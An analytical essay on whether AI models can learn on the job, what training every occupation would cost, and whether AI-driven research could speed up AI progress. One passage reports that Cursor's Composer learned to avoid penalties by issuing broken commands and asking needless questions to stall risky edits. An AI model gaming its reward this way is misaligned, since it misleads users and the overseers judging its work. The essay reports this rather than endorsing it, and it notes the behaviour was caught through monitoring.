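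Dwarkesh's main example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do it. Dwarkesh doesn't dispute this, but he argues that the training would be specific to how one laboratory prepares its slides, and that the biologist's next small task would need its own training. Employers value human workers because no one has to build a training pipeline for every part of their job.

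This kind of training is getting easier to set up. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes an MVTec feature that lets image-recognition software adapt to changing factory conditions. A similar tool might handle the slides, but someone would still have to notice that reading slides needed training, and do the same for each new task.

The first premise is not clear-cut, because models can learn on the job to some degree. Dwarkesh himself expects gradual progress, like the progress since GPT-3 in learning from examples in a prompt. He predicted that in 2026 laboratories would probably release something they called continual learning, and that matching humans could take another five to ten years. Training in advance stays useful for whatever models cannot learn on the job. Even if a much better learner arrives in 2029, a skill that a laboratory trained in 2026 could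 earn money for three years first.

The third premise is nearly true by definition if we use Chollet's definition of general AI. If general AI only requires breadth, the premise is not true by definition, because a company might achieve breadth by training skills one at a time.

### Training a common skill once

A laboratory might train its model in common skills in advance even if the model could learn them on the job. Suppose that teaching a model to use a popular accounting package costs $3.4 million, and that without this training each firm would spend $500 on corrections and extra computing while the model learned the package. Advance training would be cheaper if more than 6,800 firms used the package. At the same costs, learning on the job would be far cheaper for a procedure that only one firm uses.

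Dwarkesh accepts this reply for common tools such as web browsers, and he regards the ability to share knowledge between copies as one of the main advantages AI will have over people. But he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. Workers do a hundred things a day that require judgement and local knowledge, and these differ from person to person and from day to day. He concludes that no predefined set of skills could automate even a single job.

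That conclusion is probably too strong for highly standardised work, and he does not measure how much of a typical job is specific to the firm. His indirect evidence is that companies had not replaced many office workers outside coding with AI. He rejects the common explanation that new technology spreads slowly, arguing that a model with human abilities would be easier to take on than a new employee because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and would avoid the risk of a bad hire.

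### Giving the model more context

In response to an earlier essay in which Dwarkesh made a similar case, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that learning on the job is a problem of engineering the system around the model. A model doesn't have to store a firm's habits in its weights, in his view, if it can read about them when needed. Lambert cites an estimate that all his blog posts come to about 500,000 tokens, which would fit in the context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of some 2025 models. He expected better handling of such records in 2026, and something that feels like rapid adaptation by 2027. He thinks the resulting systems will keep learning, though not in the way humans do, and that they don't need to resemble humans to be useful.

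*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much systems gain from keeping a record of earlier work. In one of its six kinds of task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. An agent that works this out early can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

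The researchers ran each system with and without its record of earlier questions and calculated

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{with}} - \bar{r}_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{without}}},$$

where each $\bar{r}$ is an average score and $r_{\max}$ is the highest average possible. A system that averages 40 points out of 100 without the record and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

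The best result, 25.4%, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window. Software designed to manage a model's memory did no better. With GPT-5.4, keeping the whole history gave a gain of 20.1%, compared with 20.2% for one memory system, Mem0, and 8.6% for another, ACE, at more than three times the cost. Agents often repeated early mistakes even after feedback had contradicted them. They learned most in sales forecasting and almost nothing in a series of epidemiological studies, where misleading correlations confused them. Asawa and colleagues tested models from the spring of 2026 and earlier, so current ones may do better. But a larger context window alone would not have fixed these failures, because the systems already had the information and used it badly.

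*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers a wider range of jobs, with 120 series of five linked assignments for 89 professional roles. In one series, an engineer maintains the design of a processor core and needs the list of bug fixes from the first assignment in later ones. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and it passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, which has 27 on average. Claude Opus 5 did best. With feedback and a second try after each failure, it passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the series.

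If Opus had learned a lot as it went along, it should have found later assignments easier, but its pass rate did not improve steadily. It passed 86% of the first assignments and then, among the series that reached each later stage, 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%. The later assignments have longer checklists, which could hide some learning. Isolating what the agents gained from experience would require repeating the test and wiping their memory before each series.

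Written corrections seem to help more than scores do. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a model with fixed weights kept short written lessons from earlier cases and looked them up when relevant. Showing it the verified solution once after each failure raised its success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, as Ord pointed out about RL, whereas a written correction can include exactly what the model needs to change, for example that the Lisbon office now belongs to the southern region.

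### Updating the weights after deployment

Ryan Greenblatt, who also replied to Dwarkesh's earlier essay, thinks RL itself could come to resemble human learning. He guesses that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, from a colleague's reaction or their own judgement, and that the brain then makes something like an RL update. Today's models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each experience, but he considers both differences a matter of degree and thinks they are shrinking.

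Humans learn far more efficiently than models, however. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, is over 300 times as much. AI laboratories can afford this for a skill that millions of people will use, since they train it once and copy it everywhere. A skill for one biology laboratory would have to cost much less to train.

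*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared Lambert's approach with Greenblatt's. The researchers gave a nine-billion-parameter model 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a file system, a simulated science laboratory and a financial database. The model made 16 attempts at each task. The researchers scored its first attempts before it could learn from them, so the score measures only how much earlier tasks had helped. In the RL runs, GRPO adjusted a small set of added weights after each round of attempts.

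| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No learning between tasks | 28.8% |
| RL after each round | 37.0% |
| Successful earlier attempts kept in context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Context accounted for most of the improvement, which supports Lambert's view. But with earlier attempts in context, the model increasingly submitted answers on the database tasks without running a single query to test them. Adding RL gradually restored this checking, and the model still made good use of the information it had retained about the other settings. Context therefore seems well suited to providing facts about a workplace, while RL seems well suited to teaching work habits.

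The RL runs needed 16 attempts at each task and an automatic grader. An office worker cannot send a customer 16 versions of an email to see which works best. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent try each situation only once, then stores the attempt and reuses it for several updates. On an adversarial task, updating the weights helped more with later situations than keeping experience in context did, and caused less forgetting. Mirtaheri and colleagues found the opposite. One possible explanation is that the adversarial task called for changing habits more than remembering facts, but one task is too little evidence to settle this.

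A commercial example is Composer, the coding model that Cursor updates every five hours based on users' reactions. A summary on the developer site daily.dev reports that, as a result, users of Composer 1.5 kept its edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also learned to cheat by issuing broken commands, which avoided a negative reward, and by asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

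Every user gets the same updated Composer, so the model learns what programmers in general like, not how one company works. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations. Microsoft also announced updates in November for the "continuous improvement" of agents (Dotson, 2026, *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*). Products like these fit Dwarkesh's forecast that companies would release an early form of continual learning in 2026.

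Giving each firm separate weights would also complicate certification. Before a bank adopts a model, it may commission security reviews and tests with its other software, and the results apply only to the weights tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is losing this certification, rather than the computing required. Written notes are easier to manage. The bank can read, correct and delete them without changing the tested weights, although bad notes can still make the model behave badly.

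### Richard Sutton's case for a different method

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Dwarkesh that this gap is serious, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more optimistic. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, goes further and thinks it is a mistake to separate training from use at all. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says that people once had no need for the phrase "continual learning" because nobody imagined any other kind.

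Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Their premise, which they call the big world hypothesis, is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is an approximation that it has to keep correcting. If they are right, training in even a perfect copy of Excel can only partly prepare a model, because next year's data, colleagues and software will differ from anything in the copy.

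An agent that never stops learning risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites the weights that stored earlier learning. Liu, Guan and colleagues saw a milder version of this when RL in one text environment lowered a model's scores in all the others. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable" and points to the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps a network able to learn by regularly resetting a few of its least useful units. He puts large language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. Oak Lab aims to build a system with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. So far this is a goal for a new company, and it is unclear whether existing models could reach the same point another way.

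Dwarkesh shares much of Sutton's diagnosis but sees less of a divide between the two kinds of system. He thinks imitating human text gives a model a useful starting point for learning from experience, and that some future form of fine-tuning could add continual learning to language models. The value of today's training tasks depends partly on whether continual learning can grow out of language models. If it can, the skills that laboratories have trained will remain useful. If it needs a new kind of system, laboratories may have to redo much of that training, though the environments could still serve as tests.

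### Millidge and Kokotajlo on expert-made data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that much of what analysts call algorithmic progress comes from better data. He noted that Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as the much older Llama 2 but performs far better, largely because its developers chose data that matched the skills they wanted. He compared current training to the era of expert systems, when companies paid specialists to help turn their reasoning into program code. Now specialists write examples and training tasks for models to learn from. Millidge took the laboratories' need for so many examples and tasks as a sign that models still lack the core of learning that a general AI must have. He expected covering every human skill this way to be extremely slow and expensive. Dwarkesh later drew on this argument.

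An experiment that Dwarkesh published supports the claim about data, at least for pre-training. The researchers trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed to reach the same score on a set of fairly easy tests by a factor of 12.0, and newer model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so developers could get most of the benefit of better text without a newer design.

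We can infer little about RL from this result. The experiment contained no RL, and its newer data were mostly better selections of web pages, not tasks written by experts. The largest models used $10^{19}$ operations, a ten-millionth of $10^{26}$. The researchers warn that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too, and that some design improvements help only at larger scale. A comparable test of RL would train the same base model on each combination of old and new environments with old and new algorithms.

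Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, found Millidge's view reasonable but offered an opposing hypothesis. Laboratories have built a process for finding valuable skills that models lack, creating tasks to teach those skills, and adding the tasks to the next training run. He suggests that this process might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if models still learn far less efficiently than people. A company that kept doing this could itself count as a kind of general intelligence, because it would acquire new skills quickly even though each of its models did not.

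He also gave reasons why the process might speed up. Models already improve at some things, such as playing Pokémon, without being trained on them, and after enough varied training they might learn new jobs from a few examples. AI also helps to write the code for new environments, so the process is becoming partly automated. Kokotajlo didn't claim to know which hypothesis was right. He asked for numbers, particularly what it would cost to train models for every major job the way they were being trained for mathematics and coding.

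### The price of covering every occupation

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Let $N$ be the number of occupational tasks in the economy, $m$ the number of training tasks for each, $b$ the cost of building a training task and $c$ the cost of the compute to train on it. Some occupational tasks also differ between firms. If each needs $v$ variants, and every variant after the first needs a share $s$ of the original training, then

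$$\text{cost} = N\,m\,(b + c)\,\left[1 + s(v - 1)\right].$$

If each of 18,000 occupational tasks required 1,000 training tasks, and each training task cost $1,000 to build and $2,400 to run, the total would be about $61 billion, including $18 billion for building. If each occupational task had ten firm-specific variants and training on one variant didn't help with the others, the total would be about $610 billion. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody knows how many training tasks a job requires.

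The number of occupational tasks is the most certain of the inputs. The August 2026 release of O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of American occupations, lists 18,838 tasks. Each task belongs to a single occupation, so similar work can appear many times. O*NET also groups the tasks into 2,087 detailed work activities that occupations share. If a laboratory needed to train a model on each activity only once, the training would cost about $7 billion.

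| Assumptions | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 18,000 occupational tasks, one variant each | $61 billion |
| 18,838 occupational tasks | $64 billion |
| 2,087 shared work activities instead | $7 billion |
| 18,000 tasks, compute at a tenth of the price | $22 billion |
| 18,000 tasks, building and compute both at a tenth | $6 billion |
| Ten variants, no transfer between them | $610 billion |
| Ten variants, each extra one needing 10% of the training | $116 billion |
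| 1,000 variants, no transfer between them | $61 trillion |
| 1,000 variants, each extra one needing 1% of the training | $673 billion |

Mechanize estimates that American workers earn a total of about $18 trillion a year. Training once on the shared part of every occupation would cost about a third of 1% of that, which looks affordable if the training works. If each occupation had a thousand variants and training on one didn't help with the others, the cost would be more than three years of American workers' total pay.

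The compute price is open to dispute. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) assumes 64 attempts per task, each using 500,000 tokens, at the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged customers for Grok 4. That comes to $480 per task for one training run, and the paper assumes each task is used in five runs. A laboratory that values its compute at a fifth of Grok 4's price would spend $480 per task on all five runs, though longer attempts would raise the cost. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu work at Mechanize, which sells expensive tasks and benefits if laboratories think cheap ones waste compute.

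Costs should also fall over time. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI argues that the price of reaching a given level of capability drops quickly and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. The cost of building tasks may not fall as fast. The people Epoch AI interviewed said it was hard to produce more tasks without losing quality, because someone has to coordinate a growing number of builders and check their work.

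Time may be a tighter limit than money. The calculation requires 18 million training tasks. One laboratory buying 50,000 a month, the figure Foody mentioned, would need 30 years. To finish in the decade that Kokotajlo has in mind, it would have to buy 150,000 a month or have AI generate most of them. Suppliers can shorten the wait by selling the same tasks to several laboratories, but each laboratory still has to train on them.

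A thousand training tasks for each occupational task may also be too few. After training on 1,000 customer-support tasks, Mehta and colleagues' model still failed most new ones, a failure rate no employer would accept from a person. Stronger models perform better before training and may need less of it. But if each occupational task needed 10,000 training tasks, the total cost would be $610 billion, without accounting for differences between firms.

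Training a model on every listed task might still not prepare it to do whole jobs. One reader answered Kokotajlo by citing an essay that argues a project is more than a bundle of tasks. Someone has to decide which task comes next, notice when two tasks conflict and remember why the team rejected an earlier idea. A laboratory can build training tasks for this kind of judgement too, but they are longer and harder to grade. The database also includes a lot of physical work, such as repairing pipes, which a model can't learn from a copy of an office program. Excluding this work would make the total smaller, but would leave those jobs to people or robots.

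The number of variants starts to matter when each one is useful to only a few people, as with the biologist's slides. At $3,400 per training task, 1,000 tasks cost $3.4 million. An occupational task accounts for about $1 billion of American pay a year on average, so training a shared skill can repay that sum many times over, but no laboratory would spend it to save part of one biologist's time. If skills learned from other laboratories' slides transferred so well that the model needed only ten new examples, the cost would be $34,000 at the same prices, and far less if the biologist could supply the examples by correcting the model as she worked. The model would then be learning on the job in Dwarkesh's sense, and training task by task would have helped it get there.

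## Whether training for coding leads to general AI through automated research

Training a model for every job would cost far less with a learning method that needed ten examples of a task instead of a thousand. A model trained to write code might help researchers find such a method. Customers pay for coding as they pay for spreadsheet work, but a laboratory also uses coding to build its next model. Its engineers use the coding model all day, so they notice its faults quickly and can turn them into training tasks.

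*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea of machines that build better machines to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would set off an "intelligence explosion". The route from coding starts with a much narrower model, which first writes code for experiments that people have designed and later designs some itself. One of these experiments leads to a training method that needs fewer examples, and the laboratory uses it to train a model that can learn accounting or law as a new employee would.

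The path from coding to general AI could fail at any step. Code can pass its tests and still implement a misleading experiment. A well-run experiment may address a question that doesn't matter. A method that works on small models may fail on large ones. Even a model that learns quickly needs examples from real firms, which may refuse to share them.

### How much of the work AI already does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The measure counts lines that reached production and that the company could trace to Claude. Automatic tools produced some of the other lines, so people typed less than 20%. In a securities filing in October, Anthropic put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90%.

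A model can write all of a project's code without deciding anything about the project. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore also estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude led, under human supervision. The estimate was 26% for August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it depends on what those models classify as leading.

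Claude is also good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The gain depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so the 52-fold result does not mean that real training runs became 52 times faster.

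In a longer project, Claude agents investigated how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. An automated search for better learning methods could fail in the same way, by finding methods that do well only in the small experiments used to score them.

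### Why the share of code is not the speed of research

Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half reading, planning and interpreting results. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when one part of a job gets faster:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

Here $f$ is the share of time the part used to take and $k$ is how many times faster the part has become. If coding takes half the time and becomes eight times faster, the whole job becomes 1.8 times faster. Even if Claude writes all the code instantly, the job becomes only twice as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit in its own work, where people cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it.

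The amount of code has far more than doubled. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The October filing puts the increase at over 45 times for the third quarter. The two figures may count code differently, but if the amount of code measured research productivity, Anthropic's staff would have become more than five times as productive in one quarter.

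Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, nevertheless argues that the eightfold increase implies a large gain in research. If other work took half of people's time and strictly limited how much code they could use, faster coding could at most have doubled their output of code. They produced eight times as much, so they must have found worthwhile uses for it. Every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, though some colleagues at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before. A commenter on Kwa's note doubted this, reporting that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

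Employees' own estimates raise a similar problem. In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt points out that "productivity" could mean several things. For example, a researcher might have Claude draw a chart that would take four hours by hand. Measured by how long the work would have taken without AI, this saves four hours, even if the chart is worth only ten minutes of the researcher's time. Greenblatt prefers to ask how much faster employees would have to do everything, including meetings, for the company to be equally happy without AI. His low-confidence guess for Mythos Preview was 1.55 times.

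He then estimates the effect on research with

$$\text{research speed} = L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is the speed-up in labour and $C$ is the increase in compute for experiments. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to this research and the rest to larger training runs. If experiment compute stays the same, the formula gives:

| Speed-up in labour | Research speed | Overall AI progress |
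|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 1.27 times | 1.18 times |
| 4 times | 2.14 times | 1.76 times |
| 5.3 times | 2.50 times | 2.00 times |
| 10 times | 3.55 times | 2.70 times |

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers a labour exponent between 0.3 and 0.7 plausible, in which case a fourfold speed-up in labour would make overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. Whichever value is right, researchers who could write code instantly would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

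### Whether progress has sped up

To measure progress directly, staff from the outside evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

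METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Without AI's help, Anthropic's models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before, if that share and the 1.9 figure are both right. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which are also the easiest to train on, so it doesn't show that judgement or learning on the job improved at the same rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

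Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for less than half of that acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but experiments also use compute, and a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to buy more. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles the speed of research, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute partly from the incentive to buy more, so the estimate of AI's share is also uncertain.

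Google DeepMind's evidence is less favourable. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on its new model, reported no significant speed-up in the company's own AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The company's internal capability index had kept rising at its usual rate, and Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

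Google's leaders have sounded more enthusiastic. 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026; roughly, "Brin on Gemini 4") quotes cofounder Sergey Brin that same month as saying that development was accelerating and that models had begun helping to build their successors. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported at the end of November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the lab, considered such help a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

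AI's contribution may have grown between October and November, or AI may have done a lot of useful work without raising the rate of progress because each further gain was becoming harder to find. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) leans towards the second explanation. He sees AI's help with research mainly as a way to sustain progress while the cost of each improvement rises exponentially, and he expects diminishing returns from running more agents at once. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

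### Deciding which experiment to run

Researchers who train models mostly think the remaining difficulty lies outside coding. *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) records a September conversation between Dwarkesh and three of them. John Schulman cofounded OpenAI and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge is chief technology officer of Zyphra, and Charlie O'Neill leads model training at Baseten. Dwarkesh asked what technical problem would best explain why superintelligence didn't exist in 2036, if that turned out to be the case.

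Schulman answered that progress gets stuck wherever models are weakest, especially in judgement and in checking their own work. For example, in its pilot experiment for Epoch AI, Astra mistook the results of its own error for a discovery. A model can write far more code than a person without making that person a hundred times as productive. Schulman also said that each new model amazes people but starts to feel dumb after about a month.

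Millidge described a future in which AI masters everything people put into a benchmark or environment but still does poorly in the real world. He thought this unlikely because he already saw some generalisation from RL. O'Neill wondered how far today's RL-trained transformers are from the best learner that could run on a chip. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？* (roughly, "How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), 张 compared AI with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. That growth looks smooth but depended on many separate inventions, and AI progress could stall if the next step requires an invention current AI cannot make.

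O'Neill also distinguishes research with a measurable target, such as speeding up a training program, from research that has to find a new target. His example of finding a new target is the origin of GPT. DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games when Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to have a model predict the next token across large amounts of text. Optimising game scores would not have led a system to that choice. Millidge says that a self-sustaining research loop would have to set goals, pursue them, judge the results and set new goals for a long time without going off track.

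Anthropic has tested a modest form of this judgement. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, then asked models to suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The models would be useful for catching mistakes, but following their suggestions every time would have made many good decisions worse.

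Anthropic replies that the field rarely needs brilliant choices. Ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a good reason to expect AI to speed up work on current methods, but a weaker reason to expect it to produce a system that learns as efficiently as a person, since that may require one of the rare ideas.

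Schulman guessed that AI would make researchers ten times as productive in about two years, and Millidge found that plausible. Accounts of O'Neill's answer conflict. 张 reports that all three found two years credible, but a summary GPT-6 Astra wrote for Lambert puts O'Neill's estimate at five to ten years, because people would still have to absorb information and decide what to try next. Lambert expects designing and testing experiments to become ten times faster soon, but not forming hypotheses. By Greenblatt's estimate, even if researchers did everything ten times faster, AI progress would be only 2.7 times as fast unless experiment compute also grew.

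### How a narrow researcher could discover a general learner

If skills learned through RL transfer poorly, a model trained for AI research may be useless at accounting. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this wouldn't matter much, because the model could still discover a learning method that works on accounting. Learning methods can work outside the area they were developed for. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same learning algorithm, AlphaZero, can master either game when trained on it. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped the way humans learn for life on the savannah, and people now use it to learn string theory.

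Forethought, a research organisation, also suggests how to look for such a method. An AI would develop candidate methods on coding and mathematics, then test whether they help a model learn very different digital tasks, such as playing World of Warcraft or using specialised accounting software. It would keep revising the candidates until one worked on all the tasks. A laboratory could measure this transfer directly, whereas humans can learn string theory even though evolution never selected for that ability.

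These examples make it likely that a good learning method would work outside the domain where someone found it. They give less reason to think a narrow AI could find one, because people invented both AlphaZero and the transformer. A method can also work in many domains without learning efficiently in them, as the transformer does, needing far more examples than a person in each.

Forethought concedes that building an automated researcher may take a long time. Generalisation from RL "still seems to be fairly limited", and if it stays that way, laboratories may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most research tasks. They would again be training models task by task, but for one occupation instead of the whole economy. At the $3.4 million per task assumed earlier, training for 500 kinds of research work would cost $1.7 billion, which a large laboratory could afford.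 Its researchers also work in the same building, so it can study exactly where a model goes wrong. Grading is the harder problem, because although a program can measure in minutes whether a training run is faster, it may take months to learn whether a research direction was worth choosing.

New discoveries could also make the AI researcher worse at its job for a while. Current models understand transformers partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about them. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a few AI-written papers may not be enough to teach it to the next model. Forethought expects the AI to overcome this by generating its own examples, though this would take some time. Forethought thinks it unlikely that all the data problems together would more than double the length of the intelligence explosion.

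Forethought considers compute a more serious threat, because some algorithmic improvements work only in larger training runs. Progress might be half as fast if runs stayed the same size, and Forethought accepts that this could plausibly prevent research from accelerating itself. Ord's complaint about how much compute additional RL takes would then apply to automated research too, since an AI with many more ideas still needs computers to test them.

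Even an AI that learns better than current systems would still have to learn individual jobs. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. To learn a skill that only one person has, such as reading a particular laboratory's slides, the AI would have to shadow that person like an apprentice. Companies may refuse to share records that give them an advantage, but they might agree if the model trained on those records were only for their own use. Forethought guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion.

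### Whether a poor learner can invent a good one

Dwarkesh finds this plan very implausible. People have tried for most of a century to work out how to build a general learner, and he doubts that an AI without a child's basic learning abilities will succeed where they failed. He also thinks that running more copies of the AI would not help if they all lack those abilities.

However, an inventor doesn't need to have the ability it is trying to create. Evolution produced children who can learn a language or a card game, though it can't learn either itself, through an immense number of trials and a simple test, survival. An AI doing research could also use a simple test, such as giving each new learning method ten examples of an unfamiliar task and counting how many further cases the trained model gets right. Finding a better learning method would then be research with a measurable target, in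 O'Neill's sense, which models are already very good at.

Dwarkesh's objection is stronger if the test is misleading. The winning method might work only on small models, as happened with the supervision project, and each full-size trial could cost as much as a frontier training run. The AI would then have only a few trials and would need to learn a lot from each failure, which poor learners do badly. His objection is also stronger if the test doesn't reward the right method, just as game scores didn't reward next-token prediction. Partial progress might still be enough, because a method that halved the number of examples an AI needs would make the next AI better at research as well as accounting.

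### Why laboratories still teach models to make slides

Dwarkesh also argues that laboratories' spending shows they don't expect automated research soon. They now pay to train models to make PowerPoint slides like a consultant. An automated Ilya Sutskever would not need that skill, and it could soon find a way for models to learn such skills by themselves. The spending therefore suggests to him that laboratories expect models to keep generalising poorly.

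A model that makes good slides could bring automated research closer by earning revenue, even if it contributes no research ideas. As Todd notes, more revenue means more money for compute. In Greenblatt's formula, a laboratory that doubled its experiment compute with the same staff would do research 37% faster.

Whether this reply works depends on how soon a laboratory expects automated researchers. Suppose that training a model to make slides costs $100 million and brings in $20 million of profit a month, so it pays for itself in five months. A laboratory that expects automated researchers in two years should train the model, because it would have another 19 months of profit to spend on research. A laboratory that expects them in three months should spend the $100 million on experiments instead. Buying slide tasks is therefore evidence that a laboratory doesn't expect automated researchers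 within three months, but it is consistent with expecting them in two years. A laboratory unsure of the date might also buy the tasks as insurance.

Even if the spending does reflect weak transfer, that doesn't refute Forethought's argument, which depends on the learning method carrying over rather than the trained model. An outsider trying to learn what a laboratory expects from automated research would need to know how it divides its compute between research and products, and how quickly the products pay back. If a laboratory kept buying slide tasks that took five years to pay back, it would be hard to believe that it expected automated researchers in two.

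## What the answer means for investment and capital spending

A laboratory can afford to spend $100 million on slide tasks that few customers turn out to want, but a mistake about data centres would be much harder to absorb. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for the whole year total $720–740 billion. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four could together spend a trillion dollars.

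### What Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to

The laboratories rent much of their computing power from these companies, often on long contracts. Anthropic published its accounts before selling shares to the public in November, while most of OpenAI's figures come from press reports of what it told investors.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
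| Growth over the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $567 million | $13.5 billion |
| Future commitments | $895 billion | $750 billion for computing through 2030 |

Anthropic's loss followed an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company blames the loss mainly on compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts. The company also took a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. Excluding that charge and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19%.

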